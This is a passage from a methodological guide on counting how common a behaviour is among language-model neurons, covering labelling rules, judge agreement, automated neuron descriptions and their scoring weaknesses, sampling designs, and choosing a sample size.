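With $\delta = 5\%$, the limit on the error is 21 percentage points for 40 examples and about 4 points for 1,000. When the measure uses only the examples that contain the concept, $n$ is the number of those examples. If one passage in 1,000 contains chess notation, then 10,000 random passages include about ten useful ones, and the limit is 43 points. It's far better to search specifically for a few hundred passages of chess notation. Yan and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated data and vision models, but the formula is the same for text.

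### A rule written out in full

The following rule applies to the population stated earlier, the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B judged on 20 million tokens of web text and code.

> The behaviour is "fires mainly on program code". Program code is text in a programming or markup language, including comments. Tables, formulas, web addresses and chat logs are not code.
>
> 1. Find the neuron's largest absolute activation on the 20 million tokens, and use only activations of that sign. The neuron *fires* on a token if its activation is more than a tenth of this maximum.
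> 2. Divide the range from a tenth of the maximum to the maximum into five equal bands. From each band, draw eight random passages of 64 tokens, all from different documents, and mark the firing token. If a band has fewer than eight, take the rest from the band below, or from the band above if there is none below.
> 3. The judge sees the 40 passages in shuffled order and marks each one "code", "not code" or "unclear", based on the text around the marked token.
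> 4. Run the model on 200 passages of code in several languages, 200 passages that resemble code and 200 random passages without code. Count the passages in which the neuron fires.
> 5. The label is "yes" only if at least 32 of the 40 marked passages are code, with at least four in every band. The neuron must also fire in at least 100 of the code passages, at most 20 of the passages that resemble code and at most 10 of the random ones.
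> 6. The label is "undecided" if the answer depends on how the unclear passages are counted. In all other cases it is "no". A dead neuron gets "no" and the mark "dead".
> 7. The judge does not see the neuron's layer or position, the strength of any activation, the results of step 4, the other judge's marks or the running total.

The judge labels passages and never has to decide whether the neuron as a whole looks like a code neuron. This is more tedious but gives the judge less room to be generous. A computer does step 4, so testing each neuron on 600 passages takes little effort, and you can use the same 600 for every neuron.

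Step 1 must account for the sign of the activation because a gated neuron can respond to different things in each direction. Choi and colleagues show one whose strongest negative activations are on place names in the Pacific Northwest and strongest positive ones include phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". A rule that accepted a pass in either direction would give each neuron two chances to pass. The cutoff of a tenth and the numbers in step 5 are choices. The researcher should set them using practice neurons that stay out of the sample, fix them before labelling starts, and publish how the estimated prevalence changes when 32 becomes 28 or 36.

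Even with a fixed rule, a borderline neuron's label depends partly on which passages are drawn. If code makes up 80% of a neuron's firings in every band, the chance that at least 32 of 40 sampled firings are on code is about 59%. At 70% the chance is about 11%, and at 90% about 98%. A researcher can estimate how common such neurons are by redrawing the passages for a few dozen neurons and counting the labels that change. Yan and colleagues propose a version of this check in which the researcher resamples the text many times and reports every concept that comes up often for a neuron.

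Neurons labelled "undecided" should stay in the denominator. Suppose a sample of 300 neurons yields 30 yes, 252 no and 18 undecided. The share that shows the behaviour is between 10% and 16%, depending on how many of the undecided neurons show it. Dropping them gives 10.6%, which is accurate only if they show the behaviour about as often as the others. That is doubtful, since neurons tend to end up undecided because they are unusual.

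### Two judges

At least two judges should label a shared set of neurons independently, and the paper should report how often they agreed before any discussion. With only one judge, readers can't tell how much the result depends on that judge. The annotators in Elhage and colleagues' study differed by a factor of two on the baseline models.

For a rare behaviour, the plain percentage of agreement is too flattering. Suppose that two judges label the same 100 neurons. Both say yes to 6 and both say no to 86, and each says yes to 4 that the other rejects. They agree on 92% of the neurons. But each judge says yes to 10%, so two judges who labelled at random at that rate would agree on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 82\%$. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

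$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raw counts are more informative than kappa here, because at least one judge said yes to 14 neurons and both said yes to only 6 of them. Papers should print the count for each of the four combinations of the two judges' answers.

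The shared set also has to contain enough positives to show whether the judges agree about them. If 5% of neurons show the behaviour, a random shared set of 60 has about three positives, which is far too few. In a study of a few hundred neurons, it is simplest for both judges to label every neuron. A third person can settle the disagreements afterwards, but the paper should still report the original agreement figures. If one of the judges is a language model, its agreement with a person is worth reporting in the same way.

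Agreement between judges doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two judges who see only top examples may both label the invented neuron in the table a code neuron.

### Two studies that rated instead of counting

Some of the best-known ratings of neurons don't include a percentage, because the researchers wanted to compare neurons with learned features. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A single blinded annotator, one of the paper's authors, rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The annotator first formed a hypothesis about what the unit responds to, then gave up to 3 points for confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well the tokens that activated the unit fitted it, 3 for how well the unit's effects on the model's output fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. The annotator could add a point for a clean separation between fitting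 and non-fitting output effects, but only when some effects did not fit, so the maximum was 14.

The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a hypothesis. This is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding that about 35% of baseline neurons were interpretable, because a median of 0 shows only that at least half of the scores were 0, and the rest could include a fair number of high scores. The two studies also used different models and different evidence, so we can't say how much of the difference between their results comes from looking below the top examples.

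Turning such ratings into a prevalence requires a pass mark. Bricken and colleagues say, "very subjectively", that units scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable. A neuron with full marks for its inputs and none for its effects on the output scores 11, so it passes if the mark is 8 and fails if it is 12. Whether it should pass depends on whether the behaviour includes the neuron's effect on the output, which is easy to overlook when the marks are added into one total.

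*Scaling Monosemanticity* used a simpler scale on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. Claude 3 Opus read passages on which a unit fired and scored each from 0 (the unit's description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Random features scored higher than random neurons. The researchers also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They set no pass mark, so the comparison gives no estimate of prevalence more precise than "typically".

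The scale measures only whether the text fits when the unit fires. The researchers had more trouble testing whether the unit fires when the text fits, because it's hard to produce text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, and their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly each time. Such a check is much harder when a feature's description is abstract or slightly wrong. It is easier for a researcher who starts from a defined behaviour, such as firing on code, than for one who has to guess what each unit means.

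### Automatic labels for every neuron

Nobody would need a sample if a computer could label every neuron, and two groups have come close to this. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI released the results. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used a computer to generate descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

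Both projects follow three steps.

1. **Explain.** A language model, the explainer, sees passages on which the neuron fires strongly, along with its activations. In the 2023 version, according to EleutherAI, an open research group, the passages took the form of a list with one token and its activation on each line. The explainer writes a description such as "names of months".
2. **Simulate.** Another model, the simulator, sees the description and some new passages, but no activations. For every token it predicts how strongly the neuron fires, on a scale from 0 to 10.
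3. **Correlate.** The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the true ones $a_t$ over all tokens of all the passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The score of a description that is too broad depends on whether the scoring text contains cases it wrongly includes. For example, a neuron that fires only on "March" might be described as "names of months". The scoring text has 12 tokens, one of which is "March", with a true activation of 9. If no other month appears and the simulator predicts 10 for "March" and 0 elsewhere, the score is a perfect 1, since correlation ignores the difference in scale. If one of the other tokens is "May", the simulator predicts 10 there too, but the neuron stays at 0 and the score falls to 0.67.

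The passages used to score a neuron's description are mostly a poor test of whether it fits the neuron's behaviour across its whole range. Bills and colleagues used five passages on which the neuron fires strongly and five random ones. Choi and colleagues used 20 strongly firing passages and five random ones, and they state that their descriptions are therefore not representative of a neuron's behaviour across that range.

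In 2023, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Choi and colleagues improved on this by generating 25 descriptions for each neuron, separately for positive and negative activations, and keeping the one with the highest score. For neuron L31/N8883, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The description that scored 0.86 mentioned that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". With only one attempt, this neuron would probably have counted as unexplainable.

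On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, though the expert spent only about 3.6 minutes on each. Those scores come from a simulator trained on similar automatic descriptions. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the percentage of neurons scoring above 0.5 would change a great deal with the simulator, even for the same neurons and descriptions.

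Labelling every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At that price, the cost of labels is no longer the main obstacle to a complete count.

### Why this is not a census

A census of code neurons requires deciding whether each neuron is one. An automatic description is a looser summary, roughly of what the neuron's strongest firings have in common. To count code neurons, someone still has to search the 458,752 descriptions for those that mention code, and every description that is too broad, too narrow or wrong becomes a labelling error.

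Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured these errors in the best of the GPT-4 descriptions. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and tested each in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. The neuron fired on 64% of them on average. Second, the researchers searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged that about 50% of these fitted the description. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

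Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A higher cutoff would probably raise the 50%, since weak firings are less likely to fit the description, and lower the 64%, since a neuron exceeds a higher cutoff less often. They checked the generated sentences by hand and found over 95% valid, so poor test sentences don't explain the errors. Among the 300 neurons, the score's correlation with their measure was −0.1, although one would expect a weak correlation when every score is between 0.8 and 1. These were the top 0.6% of the model's neurons, so the descriptions of the rest are probably worse.

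They also tested whether the neurons affect how the model uses the concept in their description. In a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt with another year, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had this effect. A study that counts neurons that "represent" code therefore makes a stronger claim than one that counts neurons that fire on it, and its labelling rule needs to include an intervention like this.

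Small error rates can badly distort a complete count when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1% of the 458,752 neurons are code neurons, and that a search of the descriptions finds 80% of them but also wrongly picks out 3% of the others. The search returns about 3,670 true code neurons and 13,620 false ones, for a reported prevalence of 3.8%. This figure is almost four times too high, even though it has no sampling error. To correct the count, one can measure both error rates on a random sample of neurons labelled by a careful rule.

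Keeping only the descriptions with good scores is unreliable, because a score can be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 random GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, whose files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. It tested a rule that ignores the description and predicts that the neuron fires on every token of the first five passages and on nothing after that. The rule scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulator, which did use the description, scored 0.160. The rule scored higher than the simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons.

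It works because the passages differ so much in how active the neuron is. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, which measures how well the simulator picks out the right tokens, and $r_b$ is the correlation between true and predicted passage averages, which measures how well it picks out the right passages. $\eta$ and $\hat\eta$ measure how much of the variation in the true and predicted activations, respectively, is between passages. A rule that makes the same prediction for every token of a passage can score at most $\eta$, which averaged 0.288 on these neurons.

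Chen thought of the five-passage rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 used the rule. GPT-4's average within-passage correlation was 0.143, and multiplying Chen's averages suggests that roughly 0.13 of its 0.160 score came from picking the right tokens. The descriptions also contain information about the neurons, since Jev, a commercial model, scored 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them between neurons. But the score can't serve as a pass mark, because a rule that uses no information about the neuron scored 0.227, higher than the 0.160 GPT-4 scored using some. Choi and colleagues' scoring passages have a similar mix of top and random text, so their scores may have the same weakness, but Chen did not test them.

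Fuzzing, another scoring method, also has a shortcut. A language model sees the description and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit. Chen examined stored fuzzing results for 500 sparse autoencoder features on Neuronpedia, a public database. In most passages where a feature fires, its activation is strongest at the middle token. A rule of answering yes whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time (averaging over the two kinds of passage), compared with 83.8% for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. Under a more cautious assumption about where they fell, the rule was right 88% of the time, and its advantage over the language models was no longer clear. Chen recommends publishing each real score alongside the best score any rule can reach without the description. Shuffling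 the descriptions, as in the test of Jev, is an equally easy check.

A description can be accurate and deserve its score without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored their descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. When the researchers gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, the scores fell to near chance, so the method can distinguish some structure from none.

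The features from the random copies tended to fire on a single token or a few. A description such as "the word 'the'" is easy to write and predicts the firing well, so it correctly receives a good score. Heap and colleagues did not test neurons, but a count of code neurons could easily have the same problem. Curly brackets are rare outside code, and a neuron in a network that has learned nothing might respond to them by accident. The rule above only partly guards against this, by requiring the neuron to fire in half of the code passages. A researcher who wants to say that training produced the code neurons should apply the same rule, with the same judges, to a sample from a randomised copy of the model, and publish the two percentages together.

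## Drawing the neurons

A judge with a labelling rule can label any neuron, so something has to decide which few hundred the judge sees. If the labels are to support a percentage for the whole population, that has to be chance. The draw itself takes a few minutes:

1. List every neuron in the population in a fixed order, for example from L0/N0 to L31/N14335.
2. Choose a seed for the random number generator before anyone looks at a neuron, and publish it with the name and version of the software.
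3. Use the seed to put the whole list in random order.
4. Label neurons from the top of the shuffled list until the sample is complete.

The first 200, 300 or 500 neurons on a shuffled list are each a random sample. A researcher who shuffles the whole list can therefore plan a larger sample without drawing again, and can take the next neuron on the list when one can't be examined. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shuffled list is a file of about 5 megabytes. It is worth publishing along with the seed, because the same seed can give a different order in another version of the software.

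It matters when the random seed is chosen, because a researcher who dislikes one sample can easily draw another. Suppose someone labels 60 neurons, labels another 60 with a new seed, and reports the higher of the two percentages. If the true prevalence is 35%, the reported figure will be about 3.5 percentage points too high on average. Chen guarded against a similar temptation by sampling the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons before reading any of their scores.

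### Five sampling methods

A neuron's *inclusion probability* is its chance of being in the sample. The methods below differ in how they set this probability and which neurons they tend to select together.

| Method | Example for Llama 3.1 8B | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 300 neurons from the whole list | 300/458,752, or 1 in 1,529 |
| Stratified | 10 neurons from each of the 32 layers | 10/14,336, or 1 in 1,434 |
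| Systematic | every 1,434th neuron after a random start | 1 in 1,434 |
| Cluster | 3 random layers, then 100 neurons from each | 3/32 × 100/14,336, or 1 in 1,529 |
| Unequal probability | more neurons from places where the behaviour seems likely | differs between neurons, but known for each |

In a *simple random sample*, every possible set of 300 neurons has the same chance of selection. The researcher needs only the list of neurons, and the later calculations are the simplest. But chance also decides how many neurons come from each layer. The average here is 9.4 per layer, but one layer may well supply four and another 15.

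A *stratified sample* fixes how many neurons come from each part of the population. The researcher divides the population into strata, such as layers or bands of layers, and draws at random within each one. With a shuffled list of neurons, the researcher can simply keep the first ten from each layer. If neurons in different strata have different chances of being drawn, the researcher must weight each stratum's result by its share of the population when calculating the overall prevalence.

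Stratifying by layer often improves precision only slightly. If 25% of neurons show a behaviour in eight of the 32 layers, and 5% in the other 24, stratifying reduces the variance of the estimate by about 8%, so a stratified sample of 300 neurons is about as precise as a simple random sample of 327. The better reason to stratify is that it guarantees neurons from every layer, so the researcher can describe early and late layers separately. Layers often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features that closely match a single neuron account for almost none of the feature activations in early layers, but for more than half from about the middle of the model onwards.

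Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, compared stratified sampling with purposive selection, in which the researcher deliberately picks groups that together resemble the population. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review published by Statistics Canada, Neyman laid the foundations of probability sampling and showed that stratified random sampling was preferable to purposive selection as statisticians then practised it. Interpretability researchers still use a version of purposive selection when they pick an early, a middle and a late layer to represent a model. Even if those layers represent the model's range of depths, the behaviour may be more or less common in them than in the whole model.

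Under Neyman's approach, the error for a fixed number of labels is smallest when the sampling rate in each stratum is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the prevalence there. In the example with 25% and 5%, this means sampling the eight layers at about twice the rate of the others. The researcher needs a rough estimate of each stratum's prevalence in advance, perhaps from the practice neurons used to set the labelling rule.

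A *systematic sample* takes every $k$-th neuron on the list after a random starting point. *Sample Surveys*, an encyclopedia article, describes an early example by the statistician Arthur Bowley, who took every twentieth working-class household in Reading, England, in 1913. Bowley regarded this as "literally the method of stratified sampling", and it does spread the sample evenly over the layers if the list is sorted by layer.

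Systematic sampling, which takes neurons from a list at a fixed interval, can go wrong when the interval lines up with a pattern in the list. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which is 14 × 1,024, so a researcher who takes every 1,024th neuron will get the same 14 positions in every layer. This is probably harmless, since position 500 in one layer has no special connection with position 500 in the next, but shuffling the list first avoids the issue. Systematic sampling made more sense when random draws had to be made from paper records.

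In a *cluster sample*, the researcher picks groups at random and then draws neurons only from those groups. The cluster sample in the table gives each neuron the same inclusion probability as the simple random sample of 300. But two neurons in the same layer are more than ten times as likely to be sampled together, which makes the estimate much less precise if neurons in a layer tend to be alike.

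*Unequal-probability sampling* can be deliberate, as when a researcher looks harder where a rare behaviour seems likely. It can also happen by accident. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the dimensions of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google. Each layer has one shared MLP with 2,112 neurons and 128 smaller MLPs with 704 neurons each. A researcher who picks one of the 129 MLPs at random, and then a neuron within it, gives each neuron in the shared MLP only a third of the chance of the others. Picking each MLP with a probability proportional to its number of neurons solves this, because the two factors cancel. For the shared MLP, the chance is

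$$\frac{2{,}112}{92{,}224}\times\frac{1}{2{,}112}=\frac{1}{92{,}224}$$

and the same calculation gives 1/92,224 for a neuron in any of the smaller MLPs. Another accidental case arises when someone opens random passages of text and inspects whichever neurons fire there, since a neuron's chance of selection then rises with how often it fires.

### Correcting for unequal chances

Unequal chances do no harm to the average estimate if the researcher knows them and weights each neuron by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method in 1952. Let $y_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, let $\pi_i$ be its inclusion probability, and let $I_i$ be 1 if the neuron is in the sample and 0 otherwise. With $N$ neurons in the population, the estimated prevalence is

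$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Only sampled neurons contribute, because $I_i$ is 0 for all the others. Over repeated draws, $I_i$ averages $\pi_i$, so the average estimate is

$$E[\hat p]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i=p$$

which is the true prevalence. The weights cancel the unequal chances exactly, whatever those chances were. A neuron that had a 1 in 90 chance of selection simply counts for 90 neurons.

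Suppose a researcher wants to count the code neurons in a layer of 10,000 neurons. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect some property from a model's activations, flags 1,000 of them as promising. Of the flagged neurons, 400 really are code neurons, as are 180 of the other 9,000, so the prevalence is 5.8%. The researcher draws 100 neurons at random from each group. On average, 40 neurons in the flagged sample and two in the other sample will get a "yes".

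The raw share is 42 out of 200, or 21%, which is far too high. The inclusion probabilities are 1/10 for the flagged neurons and 1/90 for the others, so the weighted total is

$$40\times 10+2\times 90=580$$

and the estimate is 5.8%.

The method is right on average, but the estimate from a single sample can be wrong. Each unflagged code neuron in the sample adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. There is about a 13% chance that the sample contains none, in which case the estimate will be around 4%. A wrong label on an unflagged neuron shifts the estimate nine times as much as one on a flagged neuron, so the unflagged neurons' labels are worth checking with particular care.

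The derivation also requires every $\pi_i$ to be above zero. If some neurons have no chance of selection, their terms disappear from the average, and no weight can restore them.

### The cost of sampling few layers

A *design effect* is the variance of an estimate under some sampling method divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of neurons. For a cluster sample, it depends on the within-layer correlation $\rho$, which measures how much more alike two neurons from the same layer are than two from anywhere in the model. The correlation is 0 when layers make no difference and 1 when all the neurons in a layer get the same label.

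Write $v=p(1-p)$ for the variance of a single label. Roughly $\rho v$ of it comes from differences between layers and $(1-\rho)v$ from differences within them. With three random layers and 100 neurons from each, the researcher averages over three layers but 300 neurons, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\rho v}{3}+\frac{(1-\rho)v}{300}=\frac{v}{300}\,\bigl(1+99\rho\bigr)$$

A simple random sample of 300 has variance $v/300$, so the bracket is the design effect. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it gives a design effect of 5.95, and the 300 neurons carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Labelling 1,000 neurons in each of the same three layers would raise that figure only to 59, and it can never exceed 60. (The formula assumes a model with many layers. Allowing for the fact that Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 raises the 50 to about 55.)

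At a prevalence of 10%, $\rho=0.05$ means that prevalence varies across layers with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, which is not extreme. Gerstner and Schütze's figures for neurons that write along a direction they also read suggest a higher value. If exactly half the neurons in layers 7 to 11 of Llama 3.2 3B do this, and the other 23 layers all have the same prevalence, an overall prevalence of 25% implies $\rho$ of about 0.07.

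At a prevalence of 10%, the standard error is 4.2 points for the sample from three layers, compared with 1.7 for a simple random sample of 300 neurons. The uncertainty is even greater than these figures suggest, because the researcher has to estimate the variation between layers from only three averages. The usual correction for having so few averages raises the multiplier in a 95% confidence interval from 1.96 to 4.3, so the interval extends about 18 points either side of the estimate.

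Survey organisations accept such losses because sending interviewers to a few towns is much cheaper than sending them all over a country. Sampling neurons from only a few layers saves little by comparison, since a model has to compute its early layers to reach its late ones. At 2 bytes per value, storing every activation in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B over 20 million tokens takes about 570 gigabytes, whereas storing the activations of 300 neurons takes about 12 gigabytes, whichever layers they are in. A study that draws its sample before recording activations can therefore easily cover all the layers. Restricting the sample to a few layers makes sense mainly when the study depends on a tool, such as a transcoder, that exists only for those layers.

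All of this assumes that the researcher chose the three layers at random. If the researcher chose them deliberately, the other layers had an inclusion probability of zero, and the claim applies only to the three layers studied. Within those layers, a random draw of neurons supports an ordinary confidence interval, with no design effect for the choice of layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give a good example of limiting a claim to the layers sampled. Algebra suggests that when a gated neuron fires strongly, it responds mainly to a single input direction, roughly the sum or the difference of its up and gate weights, depending on the sign of the activation. To check this, they sampled 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B and averaged the direction each neuron was sensitive to during strong activations. They report that the averages roughly match the prediction "in 3 layers of Gemma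 3 4B". Those layers hold 30,720 of the model's 348,160 MLP neurons, or about 9%. The sample serves as a check on their general argument, which rests on the algebra. Estimating what share of the whole model's neurons follow the prediction would require sampling from the other 31 layers as well.

### Four common shortcuts

Some researchers examine the neurons with the strongest activations, which are usually the easiest to interpret. Choosing neurons this way adds a bias separate from that of showing a judge each neuron's strongest passages. Activation sizes can also differ greatly between layers. In Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the activation needed to rank among a layer's strongest few dozen on a token grows about tenfold from early to late layers. A list of the 300 strongest neurons in such a model would probably come mostly from the late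 layers. Ranking within each layer removes that imbalance, but weaker neurons still have no chance of selection, so weighting can't correct the result.

Curated lists have the same fault, although drawing at random from the list can make it harder to notice. Huang and colleagues drew their 300 GPT-2 XL neurons at random from those whose descriptions had high scores, so their error rates apply only to that group. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran an experiment that sorted each neuron's firings into clusters, using 50 neurons picked at random from those in layer 22 with at least 256 positive firings in their stored data. The filter suits the experiment, since a neuron with ten firings has little to cluster. But a prevalence estimated from those 50 would apply only to neurons that pass the filter, and an estimate for the whole layer would also require sampling the neurons it removed.

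Sampling only the neurons that a probe flags is even worse when the probe targets the behaviour being counted. A common procedure ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, code and other text. The top 300 will contain an unusually high share of code neurons because the ranking selects for them. In the layer of 10,000 neurons above, labelling only flagged neurons would give a prevalence of about 40% instead of 5.8%.

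A neuron that scores well on a probe may not show the behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski used probes to look for neurons that detect particular pairs of words, such as "social security". In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, single neurons distinguished text containing the pair from near misses with average scores between 0.85 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for almost all of the 1,500 pairs, the text on which the selected neuron fired most strongly did not contain the pair. Probes are still useful for dividing the population into strata, as in the worked example, if the researcher also samples the neurons that the probe rejected.

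Taking the first 50 neurons in each layer is much easier to defend. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so reordering them along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. Every neuron's initial weights normally come from the same random distribution, and standard training treats all positions in the layer alike. Neuron 3 is therefore no more likely than neuron 9,000 to become a code neuron, and the first 50 should be about as good a sample as a random 50.

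Chen's data on fuzzing, the scoring method in which a language model judges marked tokens, fit this. They come from one sparse autoencoder, for which Chen measured both the first 50 features by index and 500 random ones:

| Score (balanced accuracy) | First 50 features | 500 random features |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that checks only the middle token | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.790 | 0.812 |
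| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.841 | 0.864 |

The results are close, and the small differences would not change any of Chen's conclusions. But the results come from learned features in a single layer, not from neurons, and they measure how well certain scoring methods work, not how common a behaviour is. The results are encouraging but don't establish that index order is arbitrary in general.

The argument from symmetry fails if something has sorted the neurons. A pruning tool might save the remaining neurons in order of importance, and software that speeds up a model might group the neurons that fire most often. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, if each layer's list begins with the shared MLP, the first 50 neurons will all come from it, although it holds only 2.3% of the layer's neurons. Training can also make order matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one transcoder with a method that repeatedly uses only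 the beginning of its feature list, at varying lengths. The shortest length was 20,480 features, so the first 20,480 took part in every training step and later ones in fewer. The first 50 features of that transcoder are therefore not a random sample.

Partial records can also bias a sample. When Chen looked for stored fuzzing results on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 12 of the first 1,200 features had any. The features someone chose to score may not be typical of the rest. People browsing a neuron database tend to start at neuron 0, so the first few neurons in a layer may be the ones that inspired the behaviour's definition or the labelling rule.

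If a published study used the first 50 neurons of each layer in an ordinary, unmodified model, its percentage is probably fine to use. A new study has no good reason to assume that index order is arbitrary, because a random draw takes only a few lines of code and is valid whether or not the order means anything.

### Selected examples and existence claims

Much interpretability research reports neurons that researchers chose because they were striking. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that inspecting visualisations by eye can lead researchers to pick favourable examples, intentionally or not. They also object to assuming that a single neuron represents the others or the network's behaviour. They recommend showing where an example lies in the distribution of the quantity of interest, so that readers can tell whether the neuron is typical or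 extreme.

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint in *Toward Transparent AI*, a review of more than 300 works. They call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and warn that readers may overestimate a method after seeing only its best results, and that the field may come to favour methods that explain only simple parts of a network. They ask researchers to test their methods on neurons or tasks selected at random or adversarially (chosen because the method is likely to fail on them), and to state explicitly when a method succeeds only in limited cases. Of these two kinds of selection, only random selection is suitable for estimating prevalence. Adversarial examples help find a method's weaknesses, but a percentage calculated from them is also biased, but in the opposite direction from one calculated from the best results.

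Selected examples may be enough to support an existence claim, such as the claim that one neuron could switch Llama's answer from a capital to a state. Räuker and colleagues partly agree, saying that individual successes can provide useful illustrations or specific insights. Chen uses the same reasoning to present the commercial model Jev as an "existence proof" that a scorer can beat rules that ignore the description, without claiming that scorers generally do.

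Leavitt and Morcos answer that existence claims are falsifiable but weak, because finding a neuron with some property rarely reveals whether the property matters to the network. They cite a "sentiment neuron" in an older kind of language model. The neuron responded to sentiment, but other researchers later found that silencing it had little effect on how well the network detected sentiment. A random sample wouldn't answer this objection either, because the objection is about the neuron's importance. An experiment on the neuron would, which is why the capital-and-state neuron is stronger evidence than a neuron that merely fires on suggestive text.

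Selecting striking examples becomes a problem when readers assume most neurons are like them. A paper can prevent this with little extra work by printing the labels and top passages of the first ten neurons on its shuffled list, including the dull ones, beside the neurons it showcases.

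## Choosing the sample size

A researcher working through a shuffled list of neurons can stop after any number of them. How many to label depends mostly on how large an error is acceptable for the claim being made.

### The formula for a margin of error

The *margin of error* is the distance from an estimate to either end of its confidence interval. For a simple random sample from a large population, the number of neurons needed for a margin of $e$ is

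$$n_0=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected prevalence and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Israel (1992), in *Determining Sample Size*, a guide for people who evaluate farming programmes, works the formula for a prevalence of 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points:

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}=384.2$$

which rounds up to 385. The researcher doesn't know $p$ in advance, but $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%, so 385 neurons give a margin of about 5 points or less whatever the prevalence turns out to be. A good guess saves little unless the behaviour is uncommon. The formula gives 350 neurons at 35% and 139 at 10%.

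Since the formula divides by $e^2$, halving the margin takes four times as many neurons. At two minutes each, 385 neurons take about 13 hours, and the 1,537 needed for a margin of 2.5 points take about 51. Statistics Canada's *Survey Methods and Practices* advises that it can be better to accept a larger margin and use the resources saved to reduce other sources of error. For neurons, that could mean having a second judge label all 385, which takes another 13 hours. This is probably a better use of time than enlarging the sample, given how much the annotators in the Softmax Linear Units study disagreed about the baseline models.

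A margin of 5 points is too wide to be useful for a behaviour that 1% of neurons show. Statistics Canada suggests a margin of 1 or 2 points for deciding whether a government office must offer service in a minority language, which is required if at least 5% of requests are in that language. For a prevalence of 1% and a margin of half a point, the formula gives about 1,520 neurons. Assuming a prevalence of 50% to be safe would be a bad idea here, because it would raise the number to 38,416. A small pilot sample or the practice neurons can supply a rough value for $p$.

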